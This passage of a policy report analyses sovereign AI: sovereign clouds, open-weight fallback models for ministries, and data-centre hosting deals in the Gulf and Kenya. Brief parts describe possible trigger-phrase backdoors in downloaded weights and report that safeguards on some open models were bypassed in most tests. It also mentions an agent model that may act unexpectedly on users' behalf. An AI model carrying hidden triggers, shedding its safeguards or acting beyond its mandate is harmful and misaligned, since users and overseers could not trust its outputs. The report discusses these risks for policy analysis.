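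When CNAS first published the index in April, 31 percent of projects had no disclosed foreign partner. That share has since risen to 37 percent. The rise could reflect more domestic capacity or just less disclosure, because new projects often have not chosen their suppliers yet. The index also counts a small data project the same as a giant data centre, and the UAE and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment.

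A cloud can be called sovereign even when a foreign company runs it. Abu Dhabi's government leads the $3.54 billion Sovereign AI Cloud project, which has more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs. The project can keep government data inside the emirate, but Oracle, an American company, runs the service day to day.

CNAS concludes that building national data centres to escape American clouds "only shifts exposure" to another part of the American supply chain. It is right about where the exposure lies but understates how much speed matters. An American cloud company can suspend a customer in an afternoon, while a refusal to sell new chips takes years to have its full effect. Chip dependence hurts most when a state is building its first supercomputer and has no older one to fall back on, as Kazakhstan's experience shows. According to Stanford HAI, US controls significantly delayed that country's first supercomputer.

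### Europe's proposed ownership tiers

The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would write some of these distinctions into law. It sets four tiers of sovereignty, with stricter or looser requirements for European ownership and location depending on how strategically sensitive the infrastructure is. Tech Policy Press describes the aim as effectively keeping non-European providers from operating clouds for sensitive work. The act will not be binding unless the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

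The health ministry's patient records would clearly suit a strict tier, and a public chatbot about clinic opening hours a looser one. Which providers benefit will depend largely on how legislators define European control. A test based on where staff live would favour AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, while a test based on ownership would count against it and favour S3NS.

The proposal could improve Europe's terms even before it takes effect, because American cloud companies can expect to lose public contracts if they don't adapt. It would also give European providers the early government customers they need to finance new sites. But rules on ownership and location cannot produce a European AI chip, so a provider that met the strictest tier's requirements with Nvidia chips would still need American permission to replace them.

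### Is strict control worth the cost?

*Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*, from the think tank CSIS, distinguishes strong security and local data centres from stricter demands for full operational control or majority local ownership. It opposes the stricter demands and argues that a country can have sovereign AI without a sovereign cloud. That position is reasonable if the state mainly wants a model in its own language or protection for personal data, but less convincing if the state fears being cut off, because whoever operates the cloud can stop the model.

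Separate systems are also expensive. Amazon plans to spend €7.8 billion on its European Sovereign Cloud, according to The Republic of Agora's copy of the CSIS report (2025). The World Bank says computing power is easy to trade across borders, and advises governments to weigh the costs and benefits of promoting domestic data centres. A smaller state may get far more for its money by renting abroad, and may get worse terms from Nvidia if it buys chips by itself. Stanford HAI notes that some governments may do better to let a large cloud company negotiate for the chips, because it has more bargaining power.

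Local control can also mean a weaker service. About two-thirds of the models that countries have trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion in the Chinese model Kimi K3, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Some national models are still good enough for a particular job. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted the national model Apertus to translate confidential documents, a task where it outperformed Meta's Llama Scout. This comparison covers only one task and one non-frontier rival, but a government office may need a model for only a few such tasks.

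The risk of retaliation is harder to assess. The penalties BIS listed in November are for countries that tolerate evasion of chip controls, not for those that prefer local cloud companies. The draft State Department letter on "duplicative initiatives" would come closer to punishing local alternatives, if the department sent it. A state that needs a steady supply of American chips has reason to take even an unsent threat seriously, especially while its first data centre is under construction.

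Defenders of local control reply that it can deter a cut-off. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* suggests that countries could do this through control of scarce minerals or cheap energy, a large market, or valuable local data. It also warns that such leverage may work only once, because suppliers will then look elsewhere. A data centre that runs on imported chips is a weak deterrent by itself, though it may make the threat of a cut-off less useful to Washington.

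A cheaper option is for a state to control only enough to make its dependence reversible. *Programmable Sovereignty*, a Portulans Institute paper, proposes that countries back up their AI rules with a deliberately small amount of hardware, above all shared computing power. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a state maps its dependence at each layer, diversifies its suppliers and insists on being able to move its systems between them. Brookings discloses that its donors include American cloud companies, which would lose business under stricter local-ownership rules. Its proposal still fits the evidence on how quickly each kind of control works. A health ministry could run its patient-record system on a small, locally administered cluster, with its own keys and a stock of spare parts, and rent computing for less urgent work from the cheapest cloud.

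## Running open-weight models on domestic compute as a fallback

A small local cluster protects a ministry only if it can take over a foreign model's work. In June 2026, customers lost two models within hours on a Friday evening. Nobody can buy accelerators or rewrite hospital software over a weekend, so a state has to prepare nearly everything before access is cut off.

### What to prepare

The health ministry that uses a closed frontier model to summarise patient records would have to do six things in advance to keep the summaries coming after a revocation:

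1. Download a suitable open-weight model and keep copies on its own disks. Woodward and Rogoyski advise against relying on a copy that another company hosts, since a government can close that channel as easily as a developer's interface.
2. Set aside enough accelerators to hold the model and answer requests at the busiest time of day.
3. Install serving software, which spreads the model over the accelerators, queues the requests and sends back the answers. If it accepts requests in the same format as the closed model did, the hospitals' own programs need few changes.
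4. Adapt the applications. Instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another, which might leave out a dose or list a past illness as a current one. The ministry has to check the substitute's summaries and revise the instructions until doctors accept the results.
5. Practise the switch, for instance by sending one hospital's requests to the substitute for a day each month and recording what breaks.
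6. Train people to run the system, restore it after a fault and install newer models.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend regularly testing the switch to the fallback model for security-critical work. A withdrawal like the one in June would then make a service worse instead of stopping it. They also advise using at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, with an open-weight model as a backup. If one developer withdraws a model, the ministry can first move to another closed model. It needs its own cluster mainly when Washington restricts several developers at once.

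The US government has adopted a similar policy for itself. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told national-security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems.

A fallback model that acts on its own needs more care than one that writes summaries. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, warns that the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf in ambiguous situations. A ministry can limit the damage by giving such an agent narrow permissions that staff can withdraw.

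### Why Kimi K3's weights are not enough

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk. But to answer requests at a useful speed, accelerators have to hold the weights in their own fast memory. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of it, so the weights alone would fill 35 H100s. The requests being processed also take up memory, and a single request to Kimi K3 can be a million tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Moonshot recommends closely linked groups of 64 or more accelerators for running the model.

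At Isambard-AI's price of about £41,000 per GPU, the 64 GPUs needed to run one copy of the model would cost £2.6 million. The number of copies the ministry needs depends on the number of users. If 2,000 hospital staff are waiting for answers at the busiest moment, and each answer should arrive at 30 tokens a second, the ministry needs 60,000 tokens a second. If each copy produces 20,000, it needs three copies, plus a fourth in case one fails. The four copies would take 256 GPUs and cost about £10.5 million.

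The speed of 20,000 tokens a second is an assumption. The actual speed depends on the chips, the software and the length of the records, so the ministry would have to measure it. At the assumed speed, Isambard-AI could run 85 copies and serve about 57,000 people at once if it did nothing else. A machine of that size could support hospitals and essential offices through a dispute, but not a whole country's ordinary use of AI.

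Many organisations that use open-weight models neither hold a copy of the weights nor own the computers that run them. The Little Tech Association, which lobbies for small American technology companies, told the US government in July that users would ordinarily access models of this size through specialised cloud companies. An organisation that uses a model this way does not depend on the model's developer, but the cloud company, or a government with authority over that company, can still stop the service.

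### How far behind the best open-weight models are

On general tests, the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each major open-weight model's score on a single index and found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December the open-weight leader was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and had grown by a day each day since. The newest closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

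The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. So within six months of the June order, any state could download a model that matched Fable 5 on this index. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so it needs far less memory than Kimi K3.

Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models. This matters little to a state choosing among available products, but the public lag may understate how far ahead those developers are.

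Other general estimates of the lag are slightly longer. A spring analysis by Epoch AI found that it had averaged four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks the open-weight models that beat all earlier ones, and their lag has ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months. A government that plans its fallback around a three-month lag could face one twice as long when it needs the model.

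Published benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. One possible reason is that developers train, deliberately or not, on material close to the public questions. A ministry can avoid this problem by testing models on its own records, which no developer has seen.

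The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had reported a lag of four to seven months for earlier models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two analyses used different tests, so their results don't show that the gap widened between July and October.

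### The British and American test of Kimi K3

In July the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the two main tests they used.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and tests whether it can turn each one into a working attack. The model gets credit for intermediate stages, such as crashing the program, and the last stage is running any code the attacker chooses. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 computers. Attacking it involves 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

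| | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws through which the model ran code of its choice | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the network | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts |

The 76 percent average comes from The Decoder. Kimi K3 still did better than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent on ExploitBench and reached step 11 on the network.

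The testers switched off the system-level safeguards on the American closed models to measure the models' full capabilities, but ordinary customers use them with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A closed model may refuse when a hospital's security team asks it to check whether a flaw is exploitable, so the table probably overstates what an ordinary customer would lose by switching. An organisation with special access to a less restricted model, such as a Glasswing partner, would lose more.

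The network test was also easier than a real attack usually is, because the model started with access, nobody defended the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. Kimi K3's one complete attack therefore shows that it can break into small, weakly defended networks, but gives little evidence about well-defended ones.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much defensive work, including sorting security logs, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to fix first, does not need a frontier model. But they call a trailing model "a floor, not parity", because attackers may be using something better. A state could safely switch to Kimi K3 for patient summaries and still want the best closed models to protect its power grid.

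### When a fallback changes a negotiation

The number of months between two models doesn't show how much a user loses by switching. That is the frontier premium, and it depends on how fast the frontier moves and what the user needs done. If the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every *D* months, and open-weight models are *L* months behind, then

ratio of task lengths = 2<sup>*L*/*D*</sup>

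Mozilla estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, and that the length of tasks closed models can do doubles every 5.5 months. Together, these figures imply that the best closed models can do tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models can. If the doubling time fell to 2.75 months, the same lag would give a ratio of about 3. The advantage of closed models can therefore grow even if the lag in months stays the same.

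The ability to do longer tasks matters only to users who have such tasks. Mozilla finds that both open and closed models can do jobs that would take a person less than eight hours, which includes most summaries and letters. But Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, says open models are always catching up because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

Winter-Levy and colleagues define four scenarios for middle powers by the speed of progress and the size of the frontier premium. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the premium is large. In the table below, the positions of the other three are inferred from their names, and the last column applies the bargaining formula to each scenario.

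| Scenario | Progress | Premium | What a fallback does in talks with a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | Slower | Small | Improves price and terms, and stays useful for years |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Improves terms while the state keeps replacing its model |
| Tiered Access | Slower | Large | Helps with routine work but does little for access to the best models |
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Limits the damage of a cut-off but hardly affects terms |

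A fallback gives a state the most bargaining power when the developer's model offers little advantage over it, because the state's threat to walk away is then credible. Price is the easiest term to negotiate. In UK AISI's tests, on tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 at advertised prices. A buyer with such tasks has a good argument for a discount. But running GLM-5.2 on the buyer's own cluster may cost more than the advertised price suggests, especially if the cluster is often idle.

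If the premium is large, walking away would hurt the state more than the developer, and both sides know it. In Chokepoint World, a few developers have systems that others cannot easily copy, and the US government has the means and motive to restrict them. Winter-Levy and colleagues suggest that some states' best option in that world is to hold a position in the AI supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off. A cluster running last year's open-weight model would keep hospitals working, but it would not give anyone a reason to offer the state better terms.

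The premium already varies by task. Current conditions resemble the small-premium scenarios for patient summaries, but are closer to Chokepoint World for finding and exploiting software flaws. A government could therefore use its fallback to bargain hard over the price of office software while having little influence on access to the strongest security models.

A fallback can still be expensive when the premium is small. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four market futures, including one in which AI resembles crude oil because the output of different models is interchangeable but only very large companies can afford to produce it. In such a market, a state could choose among many good models and still depend on a few companies to run them. Domestic inference capacity would therefore be worth more than in a market where anybody could serve a model cheaply.

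A fallback gives a state less influence over Washington than over a developer, but it can make conditions on access easier to refuse. Woodward and Rogoyski expect states to face demands, such as limits on technology cooperation with China, in return for continued access. A state that can keep essential services running with a fallback has more time to negotiate.

### Can a state trust the weights?

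Most of the strongest candidates for a fallback are Chinese. *Open Language Models*, an October lecture (Lambert, 2026), includes a timeline of important open-weight models that predates Ergo. Every 2026 release on the timeline came from a Chinese company.

An open-weight model could contain hidden behaviour. In principle, its developer could train it to write insecure code when a request contains a certain phrase. Running the model on domestic compute keeps data such as patient records from reaching the developer, and disconnecting the cluster from the internet makes leaks even harder. Neither measure removes hidden behaviour from the weights, and testing cannot rule it out because testers may never try the phrase that triggers it.

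The Little Tech Association accepts stricter security rules in government systems for services that a foreign adversary's company controls. It opposes such rules for public copies of model weights that someone else runs, unless some foreign control or access remains. This distinction is useful, but it addresses control after the download better than what the developer did to the model beforehand. A cautious state could use Chinese weights for translation and summaries, where people read the output, and choose Ergo or a model with published training data for code that runs critical systems.

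Anyone who has a model's weights can often train away its refusals, which is a stronger objection to publishing weights than to storing them. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests but failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai. However, UK AISI also found that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

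Criminals can download an open-weight model whether or not a ministry runs it. A ministry that runs the model on its own cluster can identify users, filter requests, keep logs and close accounts, which restores some of the control the developer lost by publishing the weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that attackers adapt faster than hospitals can. If that is right, these models help a state's attackers more than they help the state defend itself, but the state still needs some means of defence.

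### Who could stop the supply?

The Chinese government or the developers could stop the release of new weights. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that Beijing might change its policy if someone used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests. Developers may also delay releases for safety reasons, as Z.ai said it did with GLM-5.3's weights. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI believed that no Chinese developer had publicly delayed a release for this reason before.

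A state's existing copies would keep working but fall further behind the leading models. If releases stopped while the lag was three months, the stored model would be 15 months behind a year later. Amazon's return to open-weight models reduces this risk, since a state could now fall back on American weights that were about six months behind in December. The Austrian research institute oiip calls the tendency of open models to catch up within months a great equaliser "for now".

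Washington could also restrict the use of Chinese weights. In July 2026, after reports that the administration was considering this, the Little Tech Association wrote to it on behalf of 179 founders and companies. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint statement arguing that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, argued the opposite case in Washington that week. Mozilla writes that the government "debated a ban and declined it".

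A future ban would probably reach American companies first, including the cloud companies that serve Chinese models to customers abroad. A state with the weights on its own machines could keep running the models, at least for a while. It would still need American chips to replace old ones, and the US government could attach conditions to the new chips. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to assume that policy can change the availability of any particular open model, and to keep lawful copies while they can.

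### What a national model adds

A national model is one that a government or local consortium builds for its own country. The builder can train a model from scratch or, more cheaply, fine-tune an existing open-weight model, which means training it a little further on local material, such as court judgments or medical notes in the national language. Woodward and Rogoyski give rough costs for both methods.

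| What the state pays for | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Inference capacity for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| A fine-tuned national model | Under $10 million per model |
| Testing models and training staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Training one frontier model in late 2027 | $1–3 billion |

The last figure leaves out much of what a frontier developer needs, including experienced researchers and the money to train the next model. A state could build several large inference clusters for the cost of one frontier model.

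Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a model which cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost less than $10 million to train in 2026. But it would only be about as capable as a model from 2023, and a state can download an open-weight model from three months ago for free. Performance is therefore a poor reason for a middle power to train its own model from scratch.

A consortium that trains a model on data it chose knows what went into the model, and it develops staff who could carry on if foreign releases stopped. Switzerland's public consortium released its model's weights, data and training code, so outsiders can check all of it. In Britain, a group of companies is building an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, with release planned for late 2026. India's government supports the Sarvam models, which are trained on Indian languages and used in health and education,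 where global developers may have neglected local needs.

A fine-tuned model starts out nearly as capable as the model it is built on, but it also inherits any hidden flaws. When a better open-weight model appears, the state has to repeat the fine-tuning. At less than $10 million each time, doing this twice a year would cost under $20 million. The ministry would also have to adapt and test its hospital software again, which could take longer than the training.

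Both kinds of national model need accelerators to run. A government that pays for a model before it pays for an inference cluster would have to rent machines to run the model, quite possibly from the same American cloud companies that a cut-off might affect.

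## Offering data-centre sites and power in return for model access

Besides preparing for a cut-off, a state with spare land and electricity can host data centres that a frontier developer needs and ask for access to the developer's models in return.

Anton Leicht calls this exchange "compute-for-access". In an interview published by 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, he described how a state could build data centres to relieve developers' shortage of inference capacity and ask in return for guaranteed access to frontier models, on terms at least as good as those in the US commercial market. The state can also ask for a share of the computing time or for investment in local companies.

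### How hosting changes the bargain

In the base example, a deal worth 100 gives the state 55. Suppose the developer can also put servers in the state and sell to customers it would otherwise have turned away, which raises the total value to 140. If neither side's fallback changes, the state gets

*x* = 20 + (140 − 20 − 10)/2 = 75

A domestic fallback worth 60 also gave the state 75, but it left the developer with only 25. Hosting leaves the developer with 65, up from 45, so the developer has more reason to keep the agreement and defend it in Washington. But the state now loses 55 if somebody revokes its access, compared with 35 before, because its fallback is still worth only 20.

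The extra 40 must be net of local losses. Suppose the data centre leaves residents 20 worse off by making electricity more expensive and water scarcer. If the negotiators count this loss, the deal is worth 120 and the state gets 65. If they ignore it, the state gets 75 but residents lose 20, so the country ends up with 55, the same as if it had not hosted the data centre.

Competition from other hosts matters just as much, because a host gains only to the extent that its site is better than the developer's next-best site. If another country offers a site worth 30 to the developer, the developer's fallback rises from 10 to 40 and the state gets 60. If the other site is as good as the state's own, the state is back at 55.

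### How badly developers need foreign sites

Developers need more capacity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that America's biggest technology companies are spending about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or roughly 2 percent of US GDP. Anthropic signed $517 billion of deals for computing power in 11 months, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

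It is less clear that AI developers need foreign hosts. When the Gulf states announced their first large deals in 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis argued that American data-centre grids were reaching their physical limits, while power shortages and slow permits held Europe back. It forecast more than 6 GW of data centres in the Middle East by 2030. But in May 2026 Anthropic found a large site in the United States, taking all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 in Memphis, as reported in Free Malaysia Today's *Anthropic taps SpaceX data centre in bid to meet AI demand* (2026). The site had been meant for xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals, and the leaders of the two companies had quarrelled in public. A developer that needs capacity badly enough to make such a deal is a good customer for a foreign host, but in this case an American competitor got the business.

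A foreign host probably has the best chance of getting model access if it can supply power sooner than an American site. Cheap electricity is less attractive, because electricity is a small part of the cost of a GPU-hour.

### The UAE campus

In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a standard offer to host countries, as part of Stargate, its programme of very large data centres. OpenAI (2025) proposed to help partner countries build data centres, adapt ChatGPT to their languages and cultures, and raise a start-up fund with them. The partners would also invest in expanding Stargate. OpenAI coordinates the initiative with the US government and wanted ten projects in the first phase. The offer does not guarantee access to OpenAI's newest models.

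The United Arab Emirates was the first partner. A week after the launch, the Emirati and American presidents unveiled a plan for a ten-square-mile, 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, is building the campus and will operate it with American companies. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), only American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers can use the computing power. The two governments also agreed to work on stricter customer checks.

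One gigawatt of the campus is Stargate UAE, which G42 (2025) says it is building for OpenAI. OpenAI expected the first 200 MW in 2026 (*Introducing Stargate UAE*). Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that Khazna, G42's data-centre company, has since finished the two buildings for this stage and begun commissioning them. This stage is 4 percent of the planned campus.

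Early reports exaggerated what Emiratis would get in return. Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) reported that the whole population would receive ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. OpenAI then clarified that the deal provided nationwide access, not free personal subscriptions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UAE signs partnership with OpenAI for nationwide ChatGPT access*. In its announcement, OpenAI also promises to support the use of its tools in government, health care and other sectors, but it does not guarantee the newest models, equal treatment with American customers or notice before access is withdrawn. A confidential contract could still contain such terms.

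In return, the UAE has to match every dollar it puts into the Abu Dhabi project with a dollar for AI infrastructure in the United States, Axios reported. G42 had already made concessions. In 2024 it sold Microsoft a $1.5 billion stake, gave an American a board seat and provided assurances about governance. White House officials welcomed the partnership because it pushed G42 to unwind its ties with the Chinese company Huawei, according to War on the Rocks.

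The UAE mainly obtained permission to import chips. In November 2025 the US government authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it meets security and reporting requirements (the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). A recent Saudi plan allows about 3.1 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, 35,000 chips would need around 109 MW, a little over half of what the first two buildings can supply. Chips to use the remaining power would need further licences, perhaps ones held by American tenants.

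Leicht thinks the UAE "couldn't ask for much" because persuading Washington to allow the chip exports was already difficult. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) treats the approvals as part of an American policy of "Compute Diplomacy". On the published terms, the UAE traded money, energy and security commitments for chips, not for secure access to models.

The campus is also at risk of attack from Iran. Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and a month later Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the UAE now plans a network of smaller sites, some possibly underground. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan, or how it would affect the cost and schedule. Air defences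 and blast-resistant concrete make a site more expensive to build, and a developer has to compare it with sites in Texas that need neither.

### Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN

HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, originally planned 1.9 GW of data centres by 2030, The Decoder reported. By September 2026, HUMAIN and its partner DataVolt had begun building the first 100 MW of a 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea (MEED, *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*, 2026). The kingdom's Public Investment Fund owns HUMAIN jointly with the oil company Aramco, which holds 49 percent according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

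Much of the capacity is for foreign customers. In October HUMAIN announced plans for up to 84 MW of additional Nvidia hardware, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)). The Dutch-based cloud company Nebius is the first customer for HUMAIN's campus at Neom, the development zone that includes Oxagon, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).

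The US government gave HUMAIN the same ceiling as G42, 35,000 GB300-equivalents, under the same kind of conditions. HUMAIN estimates that the 84 MW expansion will hold about 27,000 GPUs, some of them from Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin generation (EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026)). If they all count towards the ceiling, the expansion would use more than three-quarters of it. The US approval does not mention access to models.

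In September HUMAIN unveiled an Arabic language model that it had developed with the Chinese company MiniMax, The Information reported. The partnership gives Saudi Arabia an alternative to cite in talks with American developers, but it may also worry the American officials who decide on chip exports to HUMAIN.

### Kenya's geothermal project

Kenya tried to use its geothermal power to attract a data centre. In May 2024 Microsoft and G42 signed a letter of intent for a $1 billion investment package (Techpoint Africa's *Kenya gets $1 billion from Microsoft and UAE’s G42* (2024)). The main project was a data centre at the Olkaria geothermal field, starting at 100 MW and potentially growing to 1 GW. It was to open within 24 months of the definitive agreements, according to Site Selection. Kenyan public bodies and companies would have used Microsoft's Azure cloud there.

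No part of the data centre is running. The developers had not broken ground by September 2025, and they missed the original target of May 2026. President William Ruto blamed the electricity supply, saying the data centre would need a third of Kenya's installed capacity of about 3,000 MW (Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026)). The full one-gigawatt project would need that much, but the first stage would have needed only about 3 percent of installed capacity.

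Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) reports another explanation from people familiar with the talks. Microsoft and G42 wanted the Kenyan government to pay for a certain amount of capacity every year, and the talks broke down when the government couldn't guarantee as much as Microsoft had asked for. Semafor adds that the National Treasury had not approved the funding. These accounts are compatible, since a government that doubts its grid can carry the project has good reason not to promise years of payments.

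In May, The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands* noted that nobody had formally cancelled the project. In September, *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) still called it Microsoft's most stalled project in Africa.

Kenya reversed the usual exchange, because it had to offer the company guaranteed income before it could get a data centre, let alone ask for model access. Supporters of the project spoke of 10 GW of geothermal energy, but most of that is still undeveloped. Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) argues that control of power, minerals and governance will matter more to African AI than computing power. But Olkaria suggests that an energy resource gives a state little influence until somebody has paid for the power stations and transmission lines.

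| | UAE campus | HUMAIN | Olkaria, Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised capacity | 5 GW, including 1 GW for Stargate UAE | 1.9 GW by 2030 in the first plan; 1.5 GW at Oxagon alone | 100 MW, then up to 1 GW |
| Progress by late 2026 | First 200 MW built, commissioning under way | First 100 MW at Oxagon under construction | Stalled |
| Who owns or builds it | G42 builds it, with American partners as operators | Public Investment Fund and Aramco own HUMAIN | Microsoft and G42 would have built it |
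| Who may use it | American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers | Nebius, an unnamed American company and others | Government and business customers of Azure |
| Published promise of model access | Nationwide ChatGPT, with no guarantee of the newest models | None in the US chip approval | Azure cloud services |

Norway is also an OpenAI for Countries partner. OpenAI and its partners there undertook to "work to provide priority access" for local start-ups and researchers. This priority covers computing capacity at the site, not frontier models, and a commitment only to "work to provide" access would give a minister little to rely on in a dispute.

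### Does a host gain power after construction?

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon explained why a host country's bargaining position often improves after a foreign company has invested. Before a mining company digs, it can choose among countries, so a government has to offer generous terms. Afterwards the company cannot take the mine away. The government can raise taxes or demand a share of the ownership, and the company will usually stay as long as leaving would cost it more than accepting the new terms. Vernon called this loss of the company's bargaining power the "obsolescing bargain".

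In the example, suppose the 140 already allows for construction costs of 30 a year, which the developer pays. Once the developer has committed the money, walking away no longer saves the 30, so its fallback drops from 10 to −20. If the state then reopens the deal, the state gets 90.

The effect reverses if the state pays for construction. Without a deal, the state would then have an empty building and a debt, so its fallback drops from 20 to −10. A developer that reopens the deal can then push the state down to 60.

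| Situation | State's fallback | Developer's fallback | Value of the deal | State's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hosting | 20 | 10 | 100 | 55 |
| Hosting | 20 | 10 | 140 | 75 |
| A rival host offers 30 | 20 | 40 | 140 | 60 |
| Developer has sunk 30 | 20 | −20 | 140 | 90 |
| State has sunk 30 | −10 | 10 | 140 | 60 |

The Gulf projects resemble the case in the table's last row more than the mine in Vernon's example. G42 is building Stargate UAE for OpenAI, and Saudi state funds pay for much of HUMAIN's expansion. Long leases with penalties for leaving early would protect the builders, but they haven't published the terms of any such leases.

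Most of the money spent on a data centre goes on equipment that ages quickly, even if the developer pays. In November 2026 Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend HUMAIN up to $667 million. About $293 million is for GPUs using 25 MW, and about $373 million is for substations, power lines and grid connections that could serve up to 1 GW. The loans therefore provide nearly $12 million per megawatt for GPUs and less than $0.4 million for grid infrastructure. They may not cover the full cost of either, but the gap is large enough to show that GPUs cost far more per megawatt. When the chips become obsolete, the host needs someone to buy new ones.

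Nexithon Technologies argues that whoever controls the power connection will set the terms for everyone else. This is partly right, because a grid connection can take years to get and lasts for decades. A developer that needs power next year may pay a lot for a site that already has it. But the connection is valuable only while electricity is scarcer than chips, and a Gulf host controls the electricity but not the chips.

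Each new generation of chips also needs an American export licence. The host has to apply after spending money on buildings that are nearly useless without chips, so Washington's position strengthens more than the host's over time. In September 2026 The Information reported that G42 was considering American ownership to safeguard its access to chips. G42 would be giving up some ownership, whereas Vernon's theory predicts that hosts will demand more as a project matures.

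The developer can also withdraw its models remotely, so a government that seizes a data centre gets locked machines and no frontier model, whereas one that nationalises a mine still has the ore. The host government could still cut off the electricity or refuse permits for the next building. Such threats might win higher fees from a developer that depends heavily on the site, but they are much less likely to win lasting access to a model.

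### What oil-producing states learned

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares today's "sovereign AI" deals with the concessions that gave Western oil companies exclusive rights to land in the Middle East in the twentieth century. Aramco, then an American company, presented itself as Saudi Arabia's partner in modernisation, much as Nvidia now presents itself to governments that buy AI infrastructure.

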